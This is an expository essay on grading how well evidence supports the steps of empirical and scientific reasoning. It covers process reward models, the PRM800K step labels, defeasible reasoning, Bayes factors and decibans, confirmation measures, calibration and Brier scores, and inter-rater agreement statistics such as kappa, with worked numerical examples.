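# Grading evidential support in the steps of empirical and scientific reasoning

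## What does a grader of empirical reasoning have to judge?

Grading evidential support means judging how strongly evidence favours a claim drawn from it. Journal referees do this when they check whether an article's data support its conclusions, and fact-checkers do it when they compare a claim with its cited source. Language models now write evidence-based arguments that someone has to check, and they increasingly do the checking. Evidential support comes in degrees, and new facts can remove it. But most methods for grading a model's reasoning come from mathematics, where a line of a proof either follows from the earlier lines or does not.

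### Steps and their supervision

A language model usually writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers a hard problem. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a survey of ways to grade such writing, divides it into the query (the question plus any documents that come with it), the trace and the answer. The trace is a chain of steps, each of which moves from stated evidence or earlier claims to a new claim. The boundaries between steps are partly a matter of convention. Many graders split the trace at every sentence or blank line, so the size of a step varies with the formatting habits the model learned in training. This causes more trouble in empirical prose than in algebra, because a single sentence of empirical prose can contain a finding, a causal claim and a piece of advice.

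A developer can give feedback on the final answer only (outcome supervision) or on each step (process supervision). In reinforcement learning, where a model adjusts its behaviour to collect a numerical reward, the two differ in when the reward arrives. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) defines an outcome reward as zero at every token (word or word fragment) before the last, and a step-level reward as a number at the end of each step. Under outcome supervision, a wrong answer gets the same zero whether the error was in the second line or the thirtieth, and a right answer gets full reward even if two of the steps were wrong. *FaithMed* (2026), a project on training medical models, adds step-level rewards because a correct final answer gives little guidance on whether the steps before it kept to the evidence.

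Models reach right answers through wrong steps often enough to measure. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) ran the first full comparison of the two kinds of supervision, on grade-school arithmetic word problems. It measured final-answer errors and trace errors, meaning the share of correctly answered problems in which the reasoning contained at least one wrong step. Final-answer error was nearly equal, at 23.5% for a model that learned from answers alone and 22.3% for one that imitated human solutions. Trace error differed much more, at 12.4% for the best model that learned directly from final-answer correctness and 3.8% for the best process-based method. Using rewards from a second model, which had itself learned only from final answers, lowered the 12.4% to 5.5%, apparently because the second model had come to imitate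 judgments of steps. The trace figures should be read with caution because they depend on how the raters' judgments are combined. The 12.4% is an average over two human raters, and it falls to 2.1% if both had to see the error and rises to 22.8% if one was enough.

A process reward model (PRM) is trained to score reasoning steps. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a function that takes the problem and the steps so far and returns the probability that the latest step is correct. Developers use the scores to pick the best of many candidate solutions, to steer a search while the model is still writing, or as rewards in reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of each. Gadetsky and colleagues point out that some PRMs estimate whether a step is correct, while others estimate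 the chance that the chain of steps will still reach the right final answer. A correct step on a path unlikely to reach that answer scores high on the first measure and low on the second. Step-level rewards don't always help training. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) describes a wide range of designs for linear algebra and logical inference, none of which gave a useful training signal.

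### What the human labels in PRM800K meant

The best-known step labels come from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), in which human labelers read machine-written solutions to competition mathematics problems and marked each step positive, negative or neutral. The resulting training set, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Their process reward model (PRM) scored a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct, so one doubtful step lowers the whole score. For example, steps at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 give 0.405. Choosing the top-scoring candidate solved 78.2% of a held-out set of 500 problems, better than using a reward model trained on final answers or a majority vote among the candidates. They wrote that they did not know how far the result would extend beyond mathematics. Gadetsky and colleagues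 trained their 2026 model on the PRM800K solutions without the labels.

The paper defines its three labels in two different ways. In the main text, a positive step is correct and reasonable, and a neutral step is ambiguous, for instance because it is subtly misleading or is a poor suggestion that is technically valid. In the appendix, a neutral step is appropriate, reasonable, correct and easy to verify, a positive step also makes progress towards the solution, and every other step is negative. A subtly misleading step is therefore neutral under the first definition and probably negative under the second. Even in mathematics, these step labels mixed correctness with usefulness and with a judgment about what a reader might conclude from the step.

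For most of the collection, labelers stopped at the first negative step. Later work often does the same, on the grounds that every step after a mistake inherits it. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) counts a step as erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. Combining these two defects does little harm in a derivation, because a valid step from true lines never produces a false one, so a labeler who finds the first false line has also found an invalid inference. In empirical reasoning, however, a well-supported inference from true premises can still reach a false conclusion.

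### Validity and support

A step is deductively valid if the truth of its premises guarantees the truth of its conclusion, a relation logicians call entailment. New information can't undo a valid conclusion. Someone who knows that two numbers are even can conclude that their sum is even, whatever else they learn about the numbers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* (2004), the premises of a valid argument fully support its conclusion, while those of a good inductive argument support it only to some degree. For a long time, many philosophers held that good reasoning had to be valid. Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, dates the first serious doubts to the 1960s and takes his opening counterexample from perception. If a wall looks grey, that is a good reason to think it is grey, but it may still be another colour.

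A grader of an empirical step has to judge more than its logical form. Eagle (2023) gives an example from the history of geology in *Probability and Inductive Logic*. Ripple marks are found in a vertical rock face far from any sea. The school of Hutton and Lyell explained them by processes that still go on today. A shallow sea left the ripples, sediment buried them, and over millions of years the rock folded, rose and eroded until they were exposed again. Their rivals proposed violent mechanisms that nobody had observed. Both explanations are consistent with the marks. Deduction can rule out hypotheses that contradict the evidence, but it cannot rank those that remain. Geologists still had good reason to prefer one explanation, based on what they knew about how rock forms and on a comparison with the particular rivals available. A grader who lacks that knowledge, or who has not thought of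 the rivals, cannot tell from the wording how good the step is.

A medical example shows the same dependence in two sentences:

> In this hospital 25% of patients given drug X died, against 16% of the others (Study A). So drug X raises mortality.

Even if Study A reports exactly these figures, the conclusion may be false. Doctors may have given the drug mainly to patients who were already very ill, in which case severity of illness led to both the treatment and the deaths (epidemiologists call this confounding). The gap may also be due to chance. A grader who has considered only "the drug kills" and "the drug does nothing" will rate the step more highly than one who reads the same wording but knows how hospitals allocate drugs and has also considered that the treated patients may have been sicker.

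Philosophers call such a step defeasible, meaning that it can be reasonable now even though further evidence could overturn it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* credits Pollock with distinguishing two ways this happens. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite conclusion, such as a later trial in which drug X lowered mortality. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion. Learning that doctors had reserved drug X for the gravest cases would be one, because it removes a reason to think the drug harmful without giving any reason to think it harmless. The entry deals mainly with rules of thumb that hold in normal cases and sets scientific induction aside, an exclusion it concedes is partly artificial, but the distinction applies to Study A as well. It matters for grading because Study A may still count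 as evidence after a rebuttal, even if it is outweighed, while an undercutting discovery removes most of the step's support.

Eagle distinguishes the support that a body of evidence gives a hypothesis at one time from the way a person's opinions ought to change over time, which people tend to conflate when they talk about "induction". On that view, a grade applies to a step together with a body of evidence, so new evidence can defeat the step without anybody having reasoned badly at the start. Whoever wrote the drug X step may have had no way to learn how the doctors chose their patients, or may have had that information in the same article and ignored it. These are different faults, if the first is a fault at all.

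Written proofs also rely on unstated background, so the contrast with mathematics is less sharp in practice than in textbooks. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, counts a step as valid if its assertion follows from the combination of statements in the proof, results from the wider literature, and trivial background theory. His checking system rejected all 10 flawed proofs in a set of 21, but it also failed to verify three sound ones. One of these relied on a convention among specialists that a certain kind of group is treated as linear, which the system did not recognize and would not assume. Writing down the missing assumption makes the step permanently valid. The drug X step can't be repaired this way. Adding the premise "nothing except the drug explains the difference" would make the conclusion follow strictly, but all the doubt would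 move to that premise, and no finite list of checks could remove it.

### Three questions about one step

A single mark for the drug X step would have to answer at least three questions at once.

- Does Study A report this? The grader compares the sentence with the source: the same hospital, the same two groups, deaths and not some other outcome, 25% and 16%. This is close to a question of entailment, and someone with the article open can often settle it.
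- Does a causal conclusion follow? Here the article's figures are only the start. The grader needs to know how patients came to receive the drug and what else could have produced the gap.
- How strongly may the conclusion be stated? "Drug X raises mortality" has no hedge and no limit of place or patient. "Patients who received drug X died more often in this hospital" claims far less, and "drug X may raise mortality" lies somewhere between the two.

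The answers come apart as soon as one varies the study or the wording.

| Variant of the step | Does Study A report it? | Does a causal conclusion follow? | Does the wording fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording; doctors chose who received the drug | Yes | Not from these figures alone | No |
| Original wording; a large trial assigned the drug by lot | Yes | Yes, for patients like these | Too broad for one hospital |
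| Original wording; the percentages were readmissions, not deaths | No | No, the evidence for it is gone | No |
| "So drug X may raise mortality"; doctors chose who received the drug | Yes | Only as a possibility | Yes |

A grader that is good at one question may not be good at another. Lee and Hockenmaier separate groundedness (whether a step agrees with the information in the query) from validity (whether it follows from earlier steps), and they compared published scores of the same graders on both. On a commonsense reasoning benchmark, the two sets of scores correlated only weakly. A model built to detect entailment between two sentences did well on groundedness but scored more than ten percentage points below prompted language models on validity. The evidence is weak because the comparison covers few graders and easy material, but the result is what one would expect, since checking that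 Study A contains the number 25 is a different task from asking why those patients died.

Exam-style benchmarks tend to hide the difficulty of grading by fixing the flaw in advance. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) reproduces a test item in which a special education programme for children aged three to five improves their chances at school, and a writer concludes that a similar programme for all children would do the same. The test-taker picks the loophole from four options. The official answer is that the investigators had unknowingly included many children with other earlier schooling. That is a fair undercutting defeater, but the leap from the children studied to all children is also a weakness, and it is visible in the text without new information. A grader of real arguments has no list of options and has to decide how much each weakness weakens the argument.

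A step can be poorly supported even if its conclusion is true, so a grader should not judge it by that truth alone. Suppose large trials eventually establish that drug X does raise mortality. The original step was still poor if it rested on a comparison between very ill patients and healthier ones, and its author was right by luck. *Theoria* (Saldivar and Slivinski, 2026) builds this principle into a system for checking informal solutions. Its judges may pass a step only if the stated justification supports every change from the previous state of the argument to the next, even if the result is true or could be derived some other way. An unstated assumption therefore shows up as a change that the justification does not support. On proofs with deliberately planted errors, judges working this way caught 90.6% of hidden premises, against 62.5% for judges who assessed each proof as a whole. The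 drug X step has the same kind of hidden premise, that the two groups of patients were otherwise alike. Unlike a planted gap in a proof, which is either present or absent, this similarity is a matter of degree.

It is harder to accept that good reasoning can lead to a false conclusion. For example, a large, careful trial can find a difference that is due to chance, and a researcher can draw a suitably cautious conclusion from it that is false. A grader who marks by truth will mark that researcher down and give credit to one who reasoned badly but happened to be right.

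Labelers in mathematics had little need to worry about this. Lightman and colleagues showed their labelers the correct final answer. Uesato and colleagues gave theirs a full reference solution and counted any step containing incorrect information as a major mistake. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) notes that accurate step labels require either a human expert at every step or a formal verifier for each inference. No formal verifier can settle whether Study A warrants its conclusion, so the grader has to be an expert, who may well know how the later trials on drug X turned out. Like an answer key, that knowledge pulls the grade towards whether the conclusion is true. To grade the support, the expert has to set it aside and work from the evidence that the step's author had.

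## How can degree of support be put into numbers?

A grade of 0.7 for a step could mean that the evidence bears out 70% of what the claim asserts, or that the claim has a 70% chance of being true. People use "degree of support" for at least four quantities:

- coverage, the share of the claim's content that the evidence bears out;
- probability, how likely the claim is to be true given the evidence;
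- change in probability, how far the evidence moved the claim from where it stood before;
- amount, how much relevant evidence there is and how good it is.

The claim that a trial enrolled 400 patients in Sweden in 2019 has three parts, the number, the country and the year. A source that confirms the number and the country but gives no year covers two thirds of the claim. The claim may still have a probability of 0.95 if other details in the source point to 2019.

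The amount of evidence is the easiest of the four to overlook. The economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished it from probability because, as *Imprecise Probability and the Weight of Arguments* explains, the two can move in opposite directions. A forecast of calm weather, for example, makes wind tomorrow less probable but gives whoever hears it more evidence. The amount of evidence also affects how much new evidence should change an opinion. Someone who has seen a coin land heads in half of ten thousand tosses gives the next toss a 0.5 chance of heads. Someone who knows nothing about the coin may do the same, but a run of ten heads should change only the second person's estimate by much. Ratings such as GRADE, which medical guideline panels use, largely reflect the amount and quality of evidence.

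### One scale with several meanings

In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) graded nearly 150,000 claims from Wikipedia articles about people on a scale from -1 to 1. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, picked up to three sentences of evidence for each claim and then scored the claim against them. The evidence came from the rest of the article for claims in the introduction, and from the cited sources for claims further down.

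The scale mixes several meanings of support. The instructions define supporting evidence as sentences that would give a reader greater reason to believe the claim, which is a change in probability. A score of 1 means entailment, where the claim would have to be true if the sentences were. A score of 0 means a probability of one half, where the claim is equally likely to be true or false. Scores between 0 and 1 measure coverage, since they are for claims that are probably true in part, with some evidence missing.

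Two worked examples in the instructions show where this causes trouble. One claim states that Ottawa is a city in Ontario and that the actor Matthew Perry went to school there. With no evidence selected, the claim scores 0, although finding nothing in a document doesn't change a claim's probability, which is seldom one half. Another claim states that a scholar gave a lecture in 2015. The evidence announces her lecture for "this Thursday, February 5", without a year, and the claim scores 0.5. That score is fair as a measure of coverage but probably too low as a probability, because 5 February fell on a Thursday in 2009 and 2015 and in no year between.

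This has little effect on the main results, since most scores lie close to 0 or 1. Walden and colleagues report that 19.3% of introductory claims had no support in the article body and that 26.5% of body claims had none in their cited sources. It would matter more to anyone who trained a grader on the middle of the scale or read its 0.5s as probabilities.

### Odds, Bayes factors and decibans

Probability and change in probability are tied together by Bayes' theorem. Write H for the claim and E for the evidence. The probability that both hold is P(H) × P(E given H), and it is also P(E) × P(H given E). Setting the two equal and dividing by P(E) gives

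> P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) / P(E)

The same holds with "not H" in place of H. Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(E):

> P(H given E) / P(not H given E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E given H) / P(E given not H)]

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.8 gives odds of 4. The equation therefore multiplies the odds before the evidence (the prior odds) by the Bayes factor to get the odds after it. The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. It is useful to graders because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) points out, people who disagree about a claim's prior probability can still agree on how well the claim predicts the data.

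Alan Turing used the factor to break German naval codes, as I. J. Good, his statistical assistant in 1941, describes in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (1979). The codebreakers worked with the logarithm of the factor, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition and clerks could add up the scores. Good later called this logarithm the weight of evidence, a phrase the philosopher C. S. Peirce had used for it in 1878. (Keynes also used "weight", but for the amount of evidence.) Turing measured weight of evidence in decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm and are named after Banbury, the town where the score sheets were printed. One deciban is a factor of about 1.26, which Good thought was about the smallest change in evidence a person can perceive.

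Suppose a claim starts at a probability of 0.2, and a study's results are eight times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. The prior odds are 0.25. Multiplying by 8 gives odds of 2, or a probability of 0.67. In decibans, the claim starts at -6, the study adds 9, and the total is 3. A second study with a factor of 8, independent of the first, brings the odds to 16 and the probability to 0.94.

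Now suppose the second paper reanalyses the same patients. Anyone who has read the first paper would expect similar results from the second whether or not the claim is true, so its factor might be only 1.2. The odds then rise from 2 to 2.4 and the probability to 0.71. A grader who reads each paper alone cannot tell these cases apart, because the correct factor for the second paper depends on the evidence already provided by the first.

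New patients don't guarantee independence either. Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, adds that weights can simply be added only if the two pieces of evidence are independent both when the claim is true and when it is false, which usually requires each alternative to be a single, definite hypothesis. "Drug X does not raise mortality" covers several hypotheses, including that the gap in Study A was luck and that doctors gave the drug to the sickest patients. Suppose a gap like Study A's has a probability of 0.4 if the drug is harmful, 0.4 if it is harmless but went to the sickest, and 0.01 if it is harmless and went to ordinary patients. A grader who considers only luck gets a Bayes factor of 0.4 / 0.01, or 40. A grader who thinks there is an even chance that a harmless drug was reserved for the sickest must average 0.4 and 0.01, and gets 0.4 / 0.205, or about 2.

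A second hospital with different patients then reports the same gap. If its doctors follow the same prescribing habits as those at the first, the new factor is about 1.02, so the second study adds almost no support. The first gap had already made it almost certain that, if the drug is harmless, doctors are prescribing it selectively. A second gap is therefore expected even if the drug is harmless.

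### Which change counts as more support?

The Bayes factor is one of several ways to measure a change in probability. The simplest is to subtract the prior probability from the final one, and another is to divide the final probability by the prior. A third is to take the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is the same as the weight of evidence when a claim is compared with its denial. For a single claim, these three measures always rank two pieces of evidence in the same order by how strongly they support it. The rankings can differ when the evidence bears on different claims, and nearly every step in a set of graded steps has a different claim.

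The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes’ Theorem* gives the example of a patient who arrives at an emergency room with a headache, muscle aches and fatigue. She could have Lyme disease, which is rare in the area, or flu, which is common. She then turns out to have a fever. The figures here follow from the entry's table of frequencies.

| | Lyme disease | Flu |
|---|---|---|
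| Probability before the fever | 0.030 | 0.272 |
| Probability after the fever | 0.126 | 0.888 |
| Difference | 0.096 | 0.616 |
| Ratio | 4.19 | 3.27 |
| Likelihood ratio | 4.6 | 21.3 |
| Weight of evidence | 6.7 decibans | 13.3 decibans |

The fever supports Lyme disease more than flu when measured by the ratio, but it supports flu much more by the other two measures. The difference and the weight of evidence can also conflict. A rise in probability from 0.5 to 0.75 is a larger difference than a rise from 0.9 to 0.99, but it requires a Bayes factor of only 3, while the second rise requires 11.

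Good rejected both the difference and the ratio as measures of support. The difference is the same for a rise from 0.5 to 0.75 as for one from 0.75 to 1, although the second makes a likely claim certain. The ratio has a similar defect, because a claim that starts at 0.5 can never score above 2, even if the evidence proves it, while an unlikely claim that rises from 0.01 to 0.03 scores 3. He started from the premise that the strength of evidence can depend only on its probability if the claim is true and its probability if the claim is false. If the final probability must depend only on that strength and the prior, the measure has to rise and fall with the Bayes factor.

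The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) reports that, among the three families, only measures based on the likelihood ratio give a piece of evidence the same score whether or not a second piece is already known, provided the two are independent given the claim and given its denial. A grader who scores studies one at a time needs that property. Philosophers still don't agree on a single measure, and some think the candidates capture different and complementary kinds of support.

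The entry also describes a measure that, like the Wikipedia scale, runs from -1 to 1. It divides a rise in probability by the largest possible rise, or a fall by the largest possible fall. It equals 1 if the evidence entails the claim, -1 if the evidence refutes it, and 0 if the probability does not change. The step from 0.2 to 0.67 scores about 0.58, since the probability rose by 0.47 out of a possible 0.8. So a scale from -1 to 1 can have one meaning throughout, but only if the grader also states a prior, which the Wikipedia instructions did not require.

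### Carnap, Royall and Mayo

All of these measures treat support as a change in probability, which not everyone accepts. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap distinguished two senses of "confirmation": firmness, meaning the claim's probability given the evidence, and increase in firmness. The encyclopedia's supplement illustrates the difference with Joe, drawn at random from a population in which 3% use heroin. He tests positive on a test that catches 95% of users and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. The Bayes factor is 9.5, and his probability of being a user rises from 3% to 22.7%. The positive result is good evidence in the sense of increase in firmness, but Joe still probably doesn't use heroin.

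The standard objection to firmness as a measure of support is that evidence can lower a claim's probability from 0.99 to 0.95 and still leave the claim "confirmed". Defenders of firmness can answer that whatever follows logically from a firm claim is at least as firm, whereas evidence can increase a claim's probability without increasing the probability of what follows from it. For example, learning that a playing card is red raises the probability that it is the ace of hearts but not the probability that it is an ace. Measuring support by increase also faces the problem of old evidence, which is that a fact already certain cannot raise the probability of anything. Astronomers had known about an oddity in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it, so on this measure the oddity could not support his theory. One reply is to use the probabilities someone would have had without knowing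 the fact. The expert who already knows how the later trials on drug X turned out has to do much the same.

Richard Royall, a biostatistician, wanted to measure support without using prior probabilities. On his likelihoodist view, evidence supports one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. Evidence can thus support a hypothesis only relative to a specific rival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Bayes' theorem quotes his objection to measuring support by changes in probability, which is that two scientists who agree on every likelihood may still disagree about whether the data support a hypothesis because their priors differ.

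The entry's main objection is that few hypotheses fix a definite probability for the data. "Drug X raises mortality" does not, unless it specifies by how much and in which patients. A likelihoodist can reply by comparing definite hypotheses, such as a rise of nine percentage points against no effect. That works for a trial report, but a grader still has no score for the vaguer sentence the author wrote. The philosopher Ian Hacking raised another worry in 1972, that a likelihood ratio of 8 need not mean the same strength of evidence in different applications. Vieland (2016), in *Measurement of Statistical Evidence*, accepts the criticism and argues that the ratio can be recalibrated so that a given value means the same strength of evidence in every application.

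Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, thinks both camps leave out how the evidence came about. In *Statistical “reforms” without philosophy are blind* (2015) she separates three uses of probability: measuring belief or support, controlling long-run error rates, and measuring how well tested a claim is. She adopts the third, and holds that data count for a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, one that would probably have given a less favourable result if the claim were false.

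Severity can be calculated. Suppose a randomised trial finds nine more deaths per hundred patients on the drug, with a standard error of three. If the drug had no effect, the trial would have found a smaller difference 99.9% of the time, so the claim that the drug raises mortality has a severity of 0.999. The claim that it raises mortality by more than five deaths per hundred has a severity of 0.91, and the claim that it does so by more than eight has only 0.63. The data warrant the first claim but hardly warrant the last, so severity is useful for judging how strongly a conclusion may be stated.

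It also detects faults in the procedure. A researcher who compares 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. If the paper reports only the outcome that showed an effect, its likelihood ratio looks the same as if the researcher had planned that single comparison. In *BREAKING THE LAW! (of likelihood)* (2014), Mayo argues that such an inference is unwarranted in the particular case, whatever the long-run error rate, and even if the conclusion is known to be correct. A Bayesian can answer part of this by treating the selection as part of the evidence, since "the most striking of 20 results" has a much smaller Bayes factor than "the one result we looked for". This doesn't cover a researcher who keeps adding patients until the result looks good, because the reason for stopping doesn't affect the likelihood ratio.

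The philosopher Larry Laudan objected that severity suits single experiments and would break science into pieces, since nobody can list all the ways a large theory might be false, let alone give them error rates. Mayo replies that scientists do test large theories piecemeal, by checking for one specific error at a time. The objection matters less to graders of individual steps than to philosophers. In practice, graders have difficulty calculating severity because they need to know what else the researchers tried, and papers often leave that out.

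### Combining the grades of several steps

The right way to combine the grades of an argument's steps depends on how the steps are connected. For steps in a series, the probabilities multiply if each one is conditional on the earlier steps being true. Five such steps at 0.9 each give a probability of 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 0.59, that all five hold. If the grader scored each step without regard to the others, that probability could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9. The probability of the conclusion can be higher than that of the whole chain, because a failed argument can have a true conclusion. For example, if a premise has a probability of 0.9, and the conclusion has a probability of 0.9 when the premise is true and 0.2 when it is false, the conclusion's overall probability is (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.2), or 0.83.

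Each independent line of evidence for a claim strengthens the case, and the weights add in log-odds. For example, if two independent studies would each raise a claim's probability from 0.2 to 0.67, together they raise it to 0.94. Multiplying the two final probabilities instead would give 0.44, as if the second supportive study had weakened the case.

Another common rule takes the lowest step score as the score of the whole.

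| Structure | Correct | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five links in a series, 0.9 each | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Two independent studies, each 0.67 alone | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Two studies of the same patients, each 0.67 alone | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

A chain of reasoning can't be more probable than its least probable step, so the lowest step score is an upper limit for the whole chain. It also shows which step to try to strengthen first. But if every step scores 0.9, a chain of five steps and a chain of fifty both get 0.9, even though the probability that all fifty steps hold is only about 0.005 if they are independent.

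When two pieces of evidence bear independently on a hypothesis, their Bayes factors can be multiplied, so two factors of 8 give 64. Factors for successive links in a chain of inference cannot be combined this way. Suppose a blood test is positive in 80% of patients with liver damage and 10% of those without, and liver damage occurs in 80% of patients if a drug is toxic and 10% if it is not. Each link has a Bayes factor of 8. If the test responds only to the damage, a positive result has a probability of 0.66 if the drug is toxic and 0.17 if it is not, which gives a Bayes factor of 3.9 for toxicity.

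Walden and colleagues measured how well cited sources supported the body sentences behind an article's introduction. Most of those sentences had no citation, and 82% of introductory claims could not be traced to a source. For the rest, they scored each body sentence by either averaging or multiplying its claims' scores, then averaged over the sentences. On the same data, averaging the claims' scores gave a mean of 0.41 and multiplying them gave 0.12, so the choice of rule alone caused a threefold gap. Neither figure is the probability that an introductory claim is true, because the scores measure coverage and the calculation leaves out the link from the body sentences to the introduction.

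### Checking probabilities against outcomes

If graders state probabilities, their accuracy can be measured in several ways once it is known which claims were true. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. Of the claims that a calibrated grader puts at 0.7, about 70% turn out true. Discrimination is the ability to rank true claims above false ones. Its usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so lower is better.

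Here are three imaginary graders of the same large set of claims, half of which are true.

| What the grader does | Calibrated? | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every claim 0.5 | Yes | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Gives true claims 0.99 and false ones 0.98 | No | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Gives half the claims 0.8 and half 0.2, and is right at those rates | Yes | 0.80 | 0.16 |

The first grader is perfectly calibrated, but the scores don't help separate true claims from false ones. The second ranks every true claim above every false one, but anyone who took the numbers at face value would believe all the false claims. Ranking is enough for choosing the best of several arguments, but deciding whether to act on one requires calibrated probabilities. The third grader has the best Brier score, which is sensitive to both calibration and ranking.

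The Brier score also gives graders no reason to misstate what they think. Suppose a grader believes that a claim has probability p and reports q. The expected penalty is

> p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and the squared term is smallest when q equals p, so a grader minimises the expected penalty by reporting honestly. Statisticians call such a rule a proper scoring rule. A penalty equal to the distance between the report and the outcome isn't proper. Under that rule, a grader who believes 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 for reporting 1, and so has an incentive to exaggerate. Under the Brier score, the expected penalties for the same two reports are 0.21 and 0.30.

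A good Brier score shows that the final probabilities are accurate, but a grader can get one by remembering the later trials on drug X instead of weighing Study A. Bayes factors therefore need a separate check, such as asking the grader for a probability before and after seeing the evidence, as researchers now do with language models. The expected Bayes factor in favour of a false hypothesis is exactly 1, a theorem of Turing's that Good reports. For example, a die may be fair, or it may be loaded to show a six one third of the time. Each six gives a Bayes factor of 2 in favour of loading, and any other number gives a factor of 4/5. If the die is in fact fair, the average factor is 1/6 × 2 + 5/6 × 4/5, which is 1. A grader whose factors in favour of false claims average well above 1 over a large number of claims is therefore overrating the evidence.

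## What can a grade of support be checked against?

A grade of support for an empirical step, such as 0.7, can be checked against other experts' grades, the results of later studies, or the known answer in a case built to have one. No program settles disputes about empirical steps the way a proof checker does for a line of a proof, by accepting or rejecting the line once it is written in a formal language.

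### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two experts, A and B, each grade the same 100 steps as unsupported, partly supported or fully supported.

| | B: unsupported | B: partly | B: fully | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: unsupported | 20 | 8 | 2 | 30 |
| A: partly | 8 | 14 | 8 | 30 |
| A: fully | 2 | 8 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 30 | 30 | 40 | 100 |

They give the same grade to 64 steps. Some of those matches would happen even if both experts graded at random while using each grade as often as they do now. The chance rate is (0.3 × 0.3) + (0.3 × 0.3) + (0.4 × 0.4), or 0.34. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, divides the agreement beyond chance by the largest amount possible:

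> kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.64 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34) = 0.45

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Plain kappa counts a disagreement between "unsupported" and "fully" the same as one between "partly" and "fully". Weighted kappa gives larger gaps more weight. If a disagreement counts as one point between neighbouring grades and two between opposite grades, the experts disagree by 0.40 points per step on average, compared with 0.90 expected by chance. Weighted kappa is then 1 − 0.40/0.90, or 0.56. Squaring the gaps raises it to 0.65, so a weighted kappa is hard to interpret unless it is reported with its weights.

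Krippendorff's alpha is also one minus observed disagreement divided by chance disagreement, but it works with any number of graders, missing grades and continuous scales. Chance disagreement is calculated from the pooled grades of all graders, so alpha is lower when one grader is consistently harsher than the others. In this example both experts use the grades equally often, and alpha is 0.46 if all disagreements count the same.

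These coefficients also depend on how common each grade is. Suppose each expert accepts 90 of 100 steps, and they agree on 85 acceptances and 5 rejections. They match 90% of the time but would match 82% of the time by chance, so kappa is 0.44, slightly lower than for the pair who matched 64% of the time. Ratings of risk of bias can also show high agreement but a low kappa when most of the studies in a review deserve the same rating.

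A high kappa shows that graders use the scale in the same way, but they may still be wrong. Two doctors who both forget to ask how patients came to receive drug X may give the same wrong grade. A low kappa could come from careless graders, vague instructions or a step on which well-informed people differ, and its value doesn't show which.

### When graders disagree

The most detailed studies of such disagreement come from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). In most datasets, a few people label each pair of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral, and the majority's choice becomes the pair's label. Under a common working definition, which is looser than the one in logic, the premise entails the hypothesis if a typical reader of the premise would infer that the hypothesis is most likely true.

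Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether votes against the majority were just mistakes. They took 500 pairs of sentences from five datasets and had 50 people rate each pair on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". If every pair had one true value and raters missed it at random, the ratings for each pair would form a single hump. After removing unreliable raters, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. For each pair they fitted a single bell curve and a mixture of curves, then compared how well each predicted ten ratings they had held back. For most pairs the single curve did just as well. Where the results differed, the mixture nearly always did better, which means that the separate clusters also appeared in the held-back ratings. Averaging the ratings for such a pair can produce a value that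 hardly any rater holds.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertain Natural Language Inference*, were more concerned that three labels are too coarse. For each of 61,597 pairs, they asked crowd workers how probable the hypothesis was given the premise, and averaged two or three answers. One premise describes a man singing into a microphone. The original dataset labels all five hypotheses paired with it neutral, but the workers gave 95% to his performing a song, 14% to his performing in a bar and 0.6% to his singing the national anthem in a crowded stadium.

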